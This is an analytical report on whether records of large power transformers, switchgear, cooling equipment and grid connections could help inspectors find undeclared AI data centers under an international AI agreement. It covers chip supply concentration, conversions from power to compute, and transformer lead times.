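# Power transformers, turbines, cooling equipment and grid connections as a means of verifying AI agreements

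## How AI data centers are powered and cooled, and why verification has relied on chips

An AI data center is a building or cluster of buildings that houses thousands of chips made for AI work, called accelerators, and the equipment that powers and cools them. Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU are two well-known accelerators. Governments that agreed to limit AI development would want a way to check each other's compliance. Researchers studying how to do this have mostly started from the accelerators, proposing to locate them and then check what they are computing. In those plans, transformers, turbines and chillers matter mainly because a satellite or an electricity company might notice them. They may be more useful than that, because a large site needs power and cooling equipment whichever company made its chips.

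### From the power line to the rack, and the heat back out

Most large AI data centers take their electricity from the public grid. A transmission line brings it in at high voltage, which keeps losses small over long distances. Some sites generate their own power, often with gas turbines, so they can start operating before the grid connection is ready. Nearly all of these eventually connect to the grid, according to *Methodology*, the working notes of Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images and permits.

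A large power transformer, built to order, lowers the voltage to a level the site's wiring can handle. Switchgear (breakers and switches, usually in metal cabinets) then routes the current and cuts it off if there is a fault. Smaller transformers near the server halls lower the voltage again. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes the usual backup system. An uninterruptible power supply, which is mostly batteries, carries the load as soon as the grid fails, and diesel generators start if the outage lasts more than a couple of minutes. Finally, a power distribution unit splits the supply among the servers in a rack, the metal frame that holds them.

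Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. In older halls, fans blow cold air through the racks. In denser AI halls, pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips, and a heat exchanger transfers the heat to a second loop of water that runs outside the building. A chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine, cools this water and releases the heat into the outside air. A cooling tower cools the water by letting some of it evaporate, so it needs a steady supply to replace what is lost. Pilz and Heim estimate that cooling uses roughly 10 to 30% of a site's power and computing hardware uses 70 to 90%.

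Much of this equipment stands outdoors. Epoch's researchers distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse by the combination of cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and a nearby substation.

### Megawatts and chips

Owners rarely publish how many chips a site holds, so outsiders measure the site's size by its power. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, about what a thousand American households use.

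Converting megawatts (MW) into a number of chips requires the power draw per chip, including its share of the rest of the server. Nvidia rates its standard server, which holds eight H100s, at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or just under 1.3 kW per H100. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses about 1 kW per H100, so 10,000 H100s draw 10 MW. At the server's full rating, 100,000 H100s draw roughly 130 MW.

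That covers only the servers. Epoch AI adds 14% for the rest of the computing equipment, which brings 100,000 chips to about 145 MW of what it calls IT power. It then multiplies by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, or 1.4 for most others, to cover cooling and other overheads. The whole site can therefore need about 175 to 205 MW at its peak. Average consumption is lower, typically 60 to 80% of capacity according to Epoch, but the transformers and cooling plant still have to handle the peak.

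Newer chips do more computing per watt, so researchers convert them all to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Power per H100-equivalent varies a good deal from site to site. The table gives Epoch's estimates for five operating sites, and the last column divides power by compute.

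| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 | 1,112,000 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | 0.83 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 | 81,000 | 2.10 |

Amazon's New Carlisle is the largest operating AI data center by power, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 has the most compute. New Carlisle's computing equipment alone could draw more power than the city of San Diego, which averages about 800 MW. These are outside estimates. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts a site's power figure within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

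The outlier is Horinger, where Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists Huawei's own Ascend 910B and 910C chips. On these estimates, the site needs about two and a half times as much power per unit of compute as Colossus 2. If a country had to rely on its own weaker chips, they might not appear in foreign chipmakers' records, but it would need more transformers and cooling for the same amount of compute.

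### What there is to verify

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses "verification" for anything that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Verifying an AI agreement involves checking declared sites and finding undeclared ones, which a party was required to report but did not. Inspectors can visit declared sites, count the chips, install cameras, and rerun a sample of the jobs that the operator reported to check the report. To find undeclared sites, they depend on satellite images, electricity records, informants and records that track the chips.

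Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. As algorithms improve, a forbidden project needs fewer chips, so it can use a smaller site with fewer staff, cooling that stands out less and a more ordinary electricity bill. If the search fails, inspectors can still monitor chips at declared sites, but they see only the computing power that a party is willing to admit to.

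Tracking chips from the factory makes the search for hidden chips much smaller. If every new accelerator goes straight from the production line to a monitored site, only chips made before the agreement can be hidden, and inspectors have to search for those only once. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty based on this plan. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factories and monitor their use, allowing only very small groups of chips outside monitored sites.

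Scher and Thiergart considered searching for data centers instead, but preferred to monitor chips for several reasons. Developers are getting better at distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites, so a search for big sites could miss a big project. Secret data centers may also be hard to detect. Chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would limit. The chip supply chain is also narrow, which makes it easy to monitor, though this is the one reason that could stop holding over time. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor both, but expect chips to be more reliable.

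### Why the chip supply is easy to watch

A leading accelerator has a logic die, which is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which supply data fast enough to keep it working. A process called advanced packaging joins them with thousands of tiny wires. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) traces the logic, memory and packaging for the main American designs to four companies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the logic and does the packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

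OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* puts TSMC's share of contracts for the most advanced chips at 90%, and cites a 2024 statement by the company's leadership that 99% of the world's AI accelerators use its technology. The latest generations of chips depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, has brought these machines to market. Nikon and Canon, the other two large lithography firms, have not managed to make the technology work.

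An inspector counting new accelerators would have only a few factories to visit. Koopmanschap and Barten add that governments could, in the worst case, halt production, and that a secret factory could not make frontier chips today because the plant required is too large and complex.

An order for HBM is a much stronger sign of AI use than an order for leading-edge logic wafers. Manufacturers make HBM and advanced packaging almost exclusively for AI, and four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all the HBM in the second half of 2025. Leading-edge wafers also go into phones and PCs, and the same four companies used only about 11% of them in 2024 and 2025.

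### How far chips have spread by late 2026

Chip diffusion is the spread of accelerators, and of the ability to make them, until no small group of firms or states can account for them. As of late 2026, it has not gone far. New makers have appeared, mainly in China, but ownership of accelerators has, if anything, become more concentrated.

Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 accelerators in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so the gap in compute is wider, at 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million. That is under 4% of Nvidia's total, or about 6% at the most generous end of the estimates. Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) reports that one new Huawei chip is due in the first quarter of 2027 and another in the third.

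For verification, the source of the parts matters more than the totals. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and Epoch expects the stockpile of such foreign parts to run out in 2026. But half of the 2026 output, about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips, probably doesn't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 950PR seems to use a slower, more ordinary memory that the Chinese firm CXMT can supply. Epoch also expects the Chinese foundry SMIC to make much more of the logic than before, without extreme-ultraviolet machines. The 950PR is a weak chip and Huawei makes relatively few of them, but an inspector posted at TSMC or SK Hynix might never see one.

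Growth on this path looks slow. HBM is the main limit, and if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch does not expect China to succeed in building its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

Estimates of China's stock of AI computing power depend on what is counted. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of some 20 million worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, which would be closer to one million. Epoch counts chips that Chinese companies own and excludes smuggled ones, while ChinaTalk includes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese users access remotely through the cloud. Epoch cites an estimate that more than 100,000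 Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024, enough to fill a 130 MW site if they were all H100s.

Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anyone trying to account for most of the world's accelerators could begin with these companies.

Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, Epoch traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to a named company. The rest are harder to trace. Another 1.12 million went to Chinese buyers, whom Epoch treats as one group, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use this count but call the units "chips", think investigators could probably trace much of this as well. That would leave on the order of a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, which they take as a rough ceiling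 on the size of the largest hidden site.

The count is also going out of date quickly. Epoch's estimate of Nvidia's 2026 output is larger than what all makers combined had sold by the end of 2025, although the two figures use somewhat different conversions, so the comparison is rough. Even if investigators traced the same share of the new chips, the untraced remainder would roughly double in a year.

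Inspectors also need to know where a chip is, not just who owns it. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch's database of sites covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30 to 79%. Epoch found and measured many of those sites through their chillers, generators, substations and building permits.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking chips through their supply chain would be technically sufficient today, and production figures support this. But an agreement might have to last for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely it is that hardware will spread and supply bottlenecks will loosen, which could rule out robust verification. By then, more countries might be making their own accelerators, and smugglers could still move them in crates, which they could not do with a substation. If inspectors can no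 longer count the chips, could they rely on transformers, turbines, cooling equipment and grid connections instead?

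## What an input must be like to be useful for verification

An inspector needs inputs that leave a record or a visible sign leading to the site. Transformers, turbines and cooling equipment get most of their attention because they are in short supply, but a shortage matters much less to an inspector than to a company that wants to open a data center. Scarce inputs don't always leave such evidence, and some plentiful ones leave a lot of it.

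### Bottlenecks, chokepoints and verification hooks

A bottleneck is an input whose short supply slows building, whoever supplies it. Pilz and Heim list skilled workers among the minor bottlenecks on the growth of data centers, but nobody controls the supply of electricians, and an inspector can't use a shortage of them to find out where anyone is building.

An input is a chokepoint if so few parties control its supply that they can withhold it. It is a verification hook if making, selling or using it leaves records or other signs that outsiders can use to check compliance. High-bandwidth memory is currently both, because three companies produce almost all of it and an order for it is a strong sign of AI use. It also limits how many accelerators Huawei can make.

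Some hooks depend on records, such as an order or a permit. Others depend on a signature, a physical sign of a working site such as heat, cooling towers or steady power draw. A satellite can photograph cooling towers without anyone's permission, but only after the builder has installed them. The order for those towers exists earlier, but an inspector needs someone's cooperation to read it in a company's files.

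The difference between a chokepoint and a hook resembles one that Farrell and Newman (2019) drew for the world economy in *Weaponized Interdependence*. They studied networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub may be able to collect information about what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect. It may also be able to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

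Their main example of a hub that allows both is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. By 2016, about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries used it. When the United States and its European allies agree, they can make SWIFT hand over information and exclude a country's banks. SWIFT was a chokepoint but not a bottleneck, because its messages were not in short supply.

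The internet gave the United States only a means of surveillance. About 97% of intercontinental traffic runs through roughly 300 cables, and a few American companies dominate online services. American authorities could require these companies to provide information, but had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut another state off.

An input can be useful for verification even if no government could withhold it, because verification only requires observing the input. States may also find observation easier to accept than control. For example, a government that would never let a rival block its supply of transformers might still agree to report where they go.

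Using a hub to deny access can also destroy it as a source of information. Farrell and Newman mention that Germany responded to Britain's control of undersea telegraph cables by trying to develop wireless. Similarly, a state that feared losing access to foreign transformers would have a reason to make its own, and foreign companies would then have no records of them.

### From four properties of AI chips to six conditions

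Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked why governments might find it easier to govern AI through computing power than through data, algorithms or people. They found four properties:

- Detectability: large AI projects use thousands of chips in big, power-hungry buildings.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, which is much harder with data or an algorithm once someone has published it.
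- Quantifiability: an inspector can count chips and measure their speed.
- Supply chain concentration: a few companies dominate the key steps in making them.

They rate computing power high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration. They rate data low on detectability and concentration, algorithms low on detectability and excludability, and human talent low on quantifiability.

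These properties describe AI computing as a whole, so applying them to a transformer or a chiller requires some changes. The six resulting conditions are need, difficulty of replacement, concentration, traceability, distinctiveness and access.

Sastry and colleagues argue separately from their four properties that AI development needs computing power. Their evidence is that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. Verifiers have to establish whether sites need each type of equipment, because a site that can do without an input will not show up in records of it.

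How hard an input is to replace hardly came up for chips, because ordinary processors are so much worse than AI chips at the same work. It matters more for equipment. Every large site has to get rid of heat, for example, but it doesn't have to use a cooling tower.

An input is more useful for verification if its supply is concentrated, because inspectors can then collect the records from a few places. Concentration is also on Sastry and colleagues' original list, partly because a dominant supplier can refuse to sell.

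Traceability combines quantifiability with part of detectability. A useful record gives both the item's size and where it ended up. If inspectors know only that a country bought 500 MW more transformer capacity than it declared, they know something is missing but not where to look.

Distinctiveness, the other part of detectability, is how strongly a purchase or a sign points to AI computing rather than another use. Finding an accelerator is nearly enough to establish its purpose, but establishing what a substation is for takes much more evidence.

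Access means that the parties to the agreement can obtain the records. This condition comes from Farrell and Newman, who argue that a state needs legal or physical authority over a hub, as well as domestic institutions that let it use that authority. European privacy law, for instance, limits the data that internet companies may collect, which makes it harder for European governments to use those companies as a source of information. Studies of verification often leave this problem out. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, and note that legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles could hinder a measure before technical ones do.

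An input doesn't have to be excludable to be useful for verification. Excludability helps with enforcing an agreement, but an inspector can learn from a transformer's delivery papers without being able to switch the transformer off.

### The argument in six premises

The following case for using equipment records involves an undeclared site large enough to break an agreement and an input such as a large power transformer.

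1. Need: every site of that size needs the input, whatever chips it runs.
2. Difficulty of replacement: the builder has no substitute that would escape the records.
3. Concentration: few enough organizations supply or approve the input for inspectors to collect nearly all the records.
4. Traceability: the records give the size of each item and its final location.
5. Distinctiveness: together with what else inspectors know, the records narrow the possible AI sites to a number they can check.
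6. Access: the parties to the agreement can obtain the records.

Therefore, equipment records could reveal undeclared AI sites even after accelerators have spread too widely to track.

The argument could still hold after chip diffusion because none of its premises depends on who made the chips. More efficient chips could weaken it by letting a violator do the same computing with less power and equipment. Growth in the number of ordinary data centers could also weaken it by making a hidden AI site harder to pick out. Even if every premise holds, the records can only help inspectors locate a data center, which, as Sastry and colleagues point out, doesn't reveal which models it runs.

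Three of the premises could be false for a particular input without defeating the argument. An input doesn't have to be hard to replace if its substitute also leaves records. A builder who can't get a grid connection may buy gas turbines instead, but inspectors who collect records of both lose no information.

An input doesn't have to come from only a few companies if inspectors can get complete records some other way. Many electricity companies approve grid connections, but each site can usually connect to only one. If every company has to report, inspectors can still cover the whole country, though at a higher cost.

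An input that isn't distinctive to AI can still be useful if inspectors can account for its other uses. Suppose a country takes delivery of 400 large transformers in a year, and inspectors match 390 of them to factories, power plants and declared data centers. They then have only ten deliveries to investigate, even though nothing about the transformers themselves points to AI. This requires nearly complete records, and inspectors would have to check that a declared factory really is a factory.

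Tracking inputs is useful for verification only if a site needs at least one of them, records show where the equipment went, and inspectors can see those records. If a site can run without all of the tracked inputs, its builder can avoid leaving any evidence for inspectors to follow. Records that don't lead to a location can raise suspicion, but inspectors can't use them to decide where to look. If an importing country refuses to share its sales records, the exporting country may still have them, but this doesn't help when a country makes the equipment itself.

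One weakness in an input can also make another matter more. If an input becomes easy to replace, this is harmless when a few large manufacturers make the substitute, but not when hundreds of small firms sell it without tracking where it goes.

### Concrete, lithography machines and the end of a shortage

An input that data centers need, such as concrete, isn't necessarily useful for verification. Every large data center uses a lot of concrete, and a builder would struggle to replace it in the foundations. But local firms mix it almost everywhere, and an order for a data center looks much like an order for a warehouse, which Pilz and Heim say is similar in size. Farrell and Newman exclude such goods from their theory because a commodity with many suppliers and no network infrastructure is unlikely to have a powerful hub. A shortage would make concrete a bottleneck, but it still wouldn't be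 useful to an inspector.

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which the most advanced chips require and only ASML makes, meet nearly every condition. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop, and ASML sells so few of these enormous machines that it should know where they are. They are difficult but not impossible to replace. Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts think chipmakers could produce high-end chips without them, though much less efficiently, and the Chinese foundry SMIC is already making AI chips without them.

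ASML's lithography machines are not very distinctive to AI, because the factories that use them also make chips for phones and PCs. An inspector who tracked the machines would also find chip factories, not data centers. The machines are useful for checking chip production as long as ASML has no competitor.

Buying and installing a large power transformer would still create most of the same records if the shortage ended and any buyer could have one within a month. The manufacturer would still build each transformer to order and would need to know the voltage and capacity the customer wanted. Someone would still have to haul a very heavy object to an address, and the grid operator would still have to approve the connection.

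Inspectors would have less warning if the time between order and delivery were shorter. When it is years, they can ask questions long before a site opens, but if it were a month, they might learn of a site only when it was nearly ready.

How the shortage ended would also matter. If existing factories worked faster, the same companies would hold the records. If dozens of new manufacturers opened, production would be less concentrated. If manufacturers began to keep standard models in stock, dealers could resell them without the manufacturer knowing where they went.

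Government policy could ease the equipment shortages. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that governments consider encouraging production of the scarce equipment, fast-tracking reviews of some data center projects, and reforming the interconnection queue, the list of projects waiting to connect to the grid. If production rose enough to end the shortages, an agreement that relied on records would be more likely to survive than one that relied on scarcity. Faster reviews, however, might leave less paperwork to inspect.

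### Who has proposed using this evidence

The idea has come up several times since 2023, usually briefly. Pilz and Heim suggested that data centers could be used to measure how much computing power different actors have. They recommended megawatts as one of the best available proxies, and outsiders still rely on this measure.

They also found it infeasible to separate the AI part of the industry from the rest, because AI and general-purpose clusters sat in similar buildings. Data centers used only for AI training were uncommon then. That has changed among the largest data centers, as companies now build sites of close to a gigawatt for AI. Pilz and Heim refer readers to a follow-up, *An assessment of data center infrastructure's role in AI governance*, for a fuller treatment of policy.

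Sastry and colleagues wrote that cooling and energy infrastructure could help to estimate an actor's computing resources and verify limits on them. They didn't work out which equipment to track or who would hold the records.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct proposal, which is that suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden AI data centers, because these sites have many specialized components besides chips. This idea takes up two sentences in a list of 15 supplementary mechanisms. Mechanisms are on that list if they couldn't complete any part of the verification task alone, or if a violator could clearly get around them even when inspectors did everything well. The paper's six main layers are security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things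 like power use, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence.

Even so, they see a use for weaker evidence, because a violator's efforts to avoid it may expose them to stronger evidence. For example, a builder who chooses an unusual design to escape satellites may have to hire one of the few firms with the right experience, and someone at that firm may reveal the project. The same could happen at an equipment supplier, whose staff Baker and colleagues count among the potential whistleblowers.

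Koopmanschap and Barten's survey of eight proposals, including this one, shows that equipment has received little attention. Their eleven categories of measures for controlling what a violator can acquire include chip production caps, inspections of chip factories and a registry of chip locations, but none is for power or cooling equipment. Electricity comes up only in the search for hidden sites, for which five of the eight proposals would monitor power consumption. Koopmanschap and Barten mention sales records and building permits as possible leads, but don't examine what a transformer order could add.

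An informal suggestion from 2026 would pool many kinds of public record, including customs data, building permits, grid connection requests and job advertisements, much as banks combine small clues to spot money laundering. This would suit equipment, since no single purchase proves much. The idea is still a sketch, and nobody has shown how many false alarms it would produce.

### The case for watching only chips

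The main objection is that only chips are specific enough. Baker and colleagues cite Pilz and Heim for the claim that data centers have many specialized components. Pilz and Heim describe a range of specialized inputs, but they also write that "few components are highly specialized" and that the difficulty for builders is managing so many different ones. A hospital or a factory may buy equipment from the same manufacturers.

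Steady power use is not specific to AI either, since cryptocurrency mines and some industrial plants also run at a constant load around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or 75 MW each on average.

Distributed training also makes equipment less useful for verification, because ten small sites can use smaller and more ordinary transformers than one large site but need roughly as many chips. Scher and Thiergart give distributed training as one of their reasons for preferring chips. Baker and colleagues think that records tracking each chip from owner to owner could still work when training is distributed.

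This is a good reason to prefer chip records while they are nearly complete, but a weaker reason to ignore equipment once they no longer are, because inspectors can only follow chips from owner to owner if they can find the factories that make them. An equipment purchase also only has to give inspectors a reason to visit a site, not prove a violation as the objection implies, because they can look for the chips once inside. How distinctive the purchase is determines how many visits are wasted, which could be a few or far too many depending on the input and the size of the site.

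### How accelerators score

Accelerators are a benchmark for the other inputs. The scores below cover late 2026 and a future in which many states make their own chips. They are judgments based on facts about chip supply.

| Condition | Late 2026 | After chip diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Need | High: large AI projects use thousands | High: unchanged |
| Difficulty of replacement | High: other chips are much less efficient | Medium: consumer chips may do more of the work |
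| Concentration | High: a handful of companies make the key parts | Low: many makers in many states |
| Traceability | Medium: good at the factory, patchy after sale | Low: some factories are outside the system |
| Distinctiveness | High: companies build them for AI | High: unchanged |
| Access | Medium: a few governments could open most of the records | Low: every chipmaking state would have to cooperate |

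Traceability scores medium because Epoch AI could trace most of the chips already sold to an owner, but fewer to a site. Access also scores medium because the governments that host the main chipmakers have not agreed to share records with a rival, and China would have to open its own factories too.

Once accelerators had spread widely, they would still be necessary for AI and distinctive of it, but inspectors would struggle to get complete records of them. Records of power and cooling equipment could make up for that if they were easier to collect and follow, even if each one were much weaker evidence of AI.

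## Large transformers and switchgear

A site that needs 100 MW or more usually takes its power from a high-voltage transmission line. This requires a large power transformer, either on the site or at a nearby utility substation. The transformer can stay in service for forty years or more. Switchgear is easier to buy than these transformers, particularly at lower voltages.

### How a transformer works and why it takes so long to make

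A transformer has two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil produces a constantly changing magnetic field in the core, and this produces a voltage in the second coil. The number of turns in each coil sets the voltage:

$$\frac{V_{out}}{V_{in}} = \frac{N_{out}}{N_{in}}$$

A transformer that lowers 230 kilovolts (kV) to 34.5 kV has 15 turns in its second coil for every 100 in its first. The coils sit in a tank of oil, which insulates them and carries away heat. Manufacturers give a transformer's capacity in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a data center, 1 MVA of capacity supplies slightly less than 1 megawatt (MW).

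The largest transformers are about the size of a two-story house and weigh up to 400 tons, according to Fortune's *America's grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). Manufacturers still make them much as they did 150 years ago.

A transformer's core is made of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel. Mills roll and heat this steel so that its crystals line up in one direction, which lets the magnetic field pass through with little energy lost as heat. Only a few companies can make this steel, and Golden's *Yes, Transformers Are a Problem* identifies long waits for it as a main cause of the transformer shortage.

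Workers wind paper-covered copper into coils, largely by hand for the biggest units. Moisture weakens the paper, so workers then dry the coils in an oven under vacuum. Once the transformer is in its tank, engineers test it at well above its normal voltage and with pulses that imitate lightning. If the insulation fails, they may have to take the unit apart and rebuild a coil.

Manufacturers can't speed up production much by making the same model repeatedly. RMI's *Solving the Gridlock* counts more than 80,000 types of transformer, because utilities specify their own sizes and voltages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America’s Grid* notes that a unit built for one high-voltage system rarely fits another.

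Delivery is slow too. Haulers usually drain the oil to save weight, and they need a route with bridges strong enough for the load. Some units travel on special railcars, and waiting for a railcar can add months, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*.

### What switchgear does

The most important part of switchgear is the circuit breaker. When a fault such as a short circuit occurs, the breaker pulls two metal contacts apart, but current keeps flowing across the gap through an arc of hot gas until the breaker puts out the arc.

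Medium-voltage breakers usually do this in a vacuum. Many high-voltage breakers use sulfur hexafluoride (SF6), a gas that insulates much better than air. SF6 is also an extremely strong greenhouse gas, so some governments require owners to report how much of it they have.

A large site with its own substation has high-voltage breakers where the transmission line arrives, and rows of medium-voltage cabinets that divide the power among its buildings. The high-voltage equipment is more useful to an inspector because fewer customers buy it, while hospitals, factories and shopping centers all use medium-voltage cabinets.

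### How long buyers wait

Before the pandemic, a large transformer took 30 to 60 weeks to arrive, depending partly on whether the manufacturer had already built the same design, according to Power Magazine. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average wait at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, when large units took 80 to 210 weeks.

Power transformers had an average lead time of 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, according to a survey in Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). Generator step-up transformers, which raise the voltage of a power plant's output for the grid, took 143 weeks. Both lead times had fallen slightly since the previous quarter.

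More recent estimates are similar. The Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026), published in November, gives an average wait of 130 weeks, or two and a half years, though this figure could come from the same survey. In May, pv magazine (2026) cited PwC analysts' estimate of up to four years for high-capacity units, which is about the top of the range for 2024. The shortage seems to have leveled off but not ended.

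It isn't only American. Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, finds that large transformers take well over 24 months in most major markets.

Switchgear arrived much faster than large transformers, taking 44 weeks on average in Wood Mackenzie's 2025 survey. High-voltage breakers can take far longer. The Cobb County Courier reports that the wait was about 151 weeks in late 2023.

Long waits for delivery give inspectors more warning, but they might not slow a violator much. Yury Dvorkin, an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, says in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) that manufacturers will deliver first to whoever pays the highest premium. A government determined to build a secret AI project could probably outbid a small utility for earlier delivery.

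### The Johns Hopkins forecast

In November 2026, Dvorkin and his doctoral student Boyu Yao published a journal article with the most detailed recent forecast of the American shortage. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) covers transformers, the converters and inverters that connect wind farms, solar farms and batteries to the grid, and the backup power supplies in data centers.

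They first estimated how much equipment the country will need each year, including replacements for old equipment:

$$I_y = N_y + \sum_{a=1}^{y-1} f_a \, I_{y-a}$$

Here *I* is the total capacity that companies must install in year *y*, and *N* is the part that serves new power plants and new demand. The sum is the capacity needed for replacements. For each age *a*, it multiplies the capacity installed *a* years earlier by *f*, the fraction that fails at that age. Half of all transformers last about 46 years under the more optimistic failure rates and about 39 years under the pessimistic ones.

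They then worked out what materials this equipment would require. An ordinary transformer takes about 1,030 tons of steel and 66 tons of copper per gigavolt-ampere (GVA, or 1,000 MVA). They used trade and industry data to estimate how much of each material would reach equipment makers, then calculated how much equipment the makers could build with it.

The baseline scenario assumes moderate growth in electricity demand, data centers and electric vehicles, and the high-growth scenario assumes faster growth in all three. The table gives the results for 2030. Each of the last two rows shows the result of changing one assumption in the high-growth scenario with normal equipment lifetimes.

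| Scenario for 2030 | Shortfall, all equipment | Shortfall, transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 120 GVA (16.0%) | None |
| High growth | 270 GVA (28.5%) | 107 GVA (14.5%) |
| High growth, shorter equipment lifetimes | 274 GVA (28.6%) | 93 GVA (12.6%) |
| High growth, 70% less material from less predictable trading partners | 343 GVA (36.2%) | 185 GVA (25.0%) |
| High growth, 10% fewer new transformers needed | 194 GVA (22.3%) | 33 GVA (5.0%) |

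The saving in the last row comes from monitoring transformers in real time, so that operators can safely run them harder. Copper runs out first, in 2027, and steel and nickel get close to their limits by 2030. The total is sensitive to how much material equipment makers can get. The high-growth shortfall ranges from 202 to 347 GVA across the range of shares they received between 2012 and 2021.

These figures are a poor guide to how long anyone will wait for a transformer. Yao and Dvorkin couldn't get good data on factory capacity, so they used materials as a stand-in. Their model also gives most transformers priority when materials run short. As a result, it shows no shortage of grid transformers before 2030, although buyers already wait more than two years. They acknowledge that factory limits could make real shortages worse, and they present the numbers as scenarios rather than forecasts.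 Their baseline scenario has no transformer shortages, but Dvorkin told Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, that shortages are likely by 2030 even without the fastest growth in demand.

For verification, the study is more useful for showing how much legitimate demand could hide a secret purchase. In the high-growth scenario, the United States needs about 739 GVA of grid transformers in 2030. One 200 MVA unit is less than 0.03% of that. Inspectors looking only at national totals would not notice it, so they would have to track individual transformers.

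### Doing without a large new transformer

The electrical equipment a site needs depends on where it gets its power. A site that generates its own electricity at medium voltage, for example, may not need a large transformer. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026) identifies the critical electrical equipment for AI data centers under three arrangements: grid power, generation on the customer's side of the meter, and temporary off-grid power. RAND's concern is whether weak supply chains will stop the United States from meeting AI's demand for power by 2030, but inspectors would need a similar list.

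A builder who does use the grid could install several smaller transformers in parallel. Many sites already have more than one, so that a single failure doesn't shut them down. Three 70 MVA units can replace one 200 MVA unit, and they are easier to transport. But if they connect to a transmission line, each has to withstand the line's full voltage. The manufacturer would still build them to order, and each would have its own records for inspectors to find.

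Much smaller transformers are a bigger problem for inspectors. The three-phase models that stand on concrete pads outside shops and offices took 46 weeks to deliver in Wood Mackenzie's survey, and utilities buy them in the thousands. Each typically handles a few megawatts at most, so a large site would need dozens. The local lines that feed them also have limited capacity, and a utility delivering 100 MW this way would normally need a large transformer at its own substation, even if the site didn't buy one.

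Used transformers leave less evidence, because the factory that made them may have no part in the sale. Yao and Dvorkin describe refurbishment and life extension as rare in practice, and leave both out of their model. A buyer also has to find a used unit with the right voltages, which limits the market, but a government could still move a transformer from a closed steelworks or power station without buying anything.

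Solid-state transformers replace most of the iron and copper with fast-switching electronics. Golden reports that they can be up to 14 times smaller and about 40 times lighter than the equipment they replace, and they contain almost no grain-oriented steel. They are just entering the market. Amperesand, a startup that raised $80 million in late 2025, is delivering its first commercial units in 2026, and its intended customers include big data center operators. Another startup, DG Matrix, has raised $60 million.

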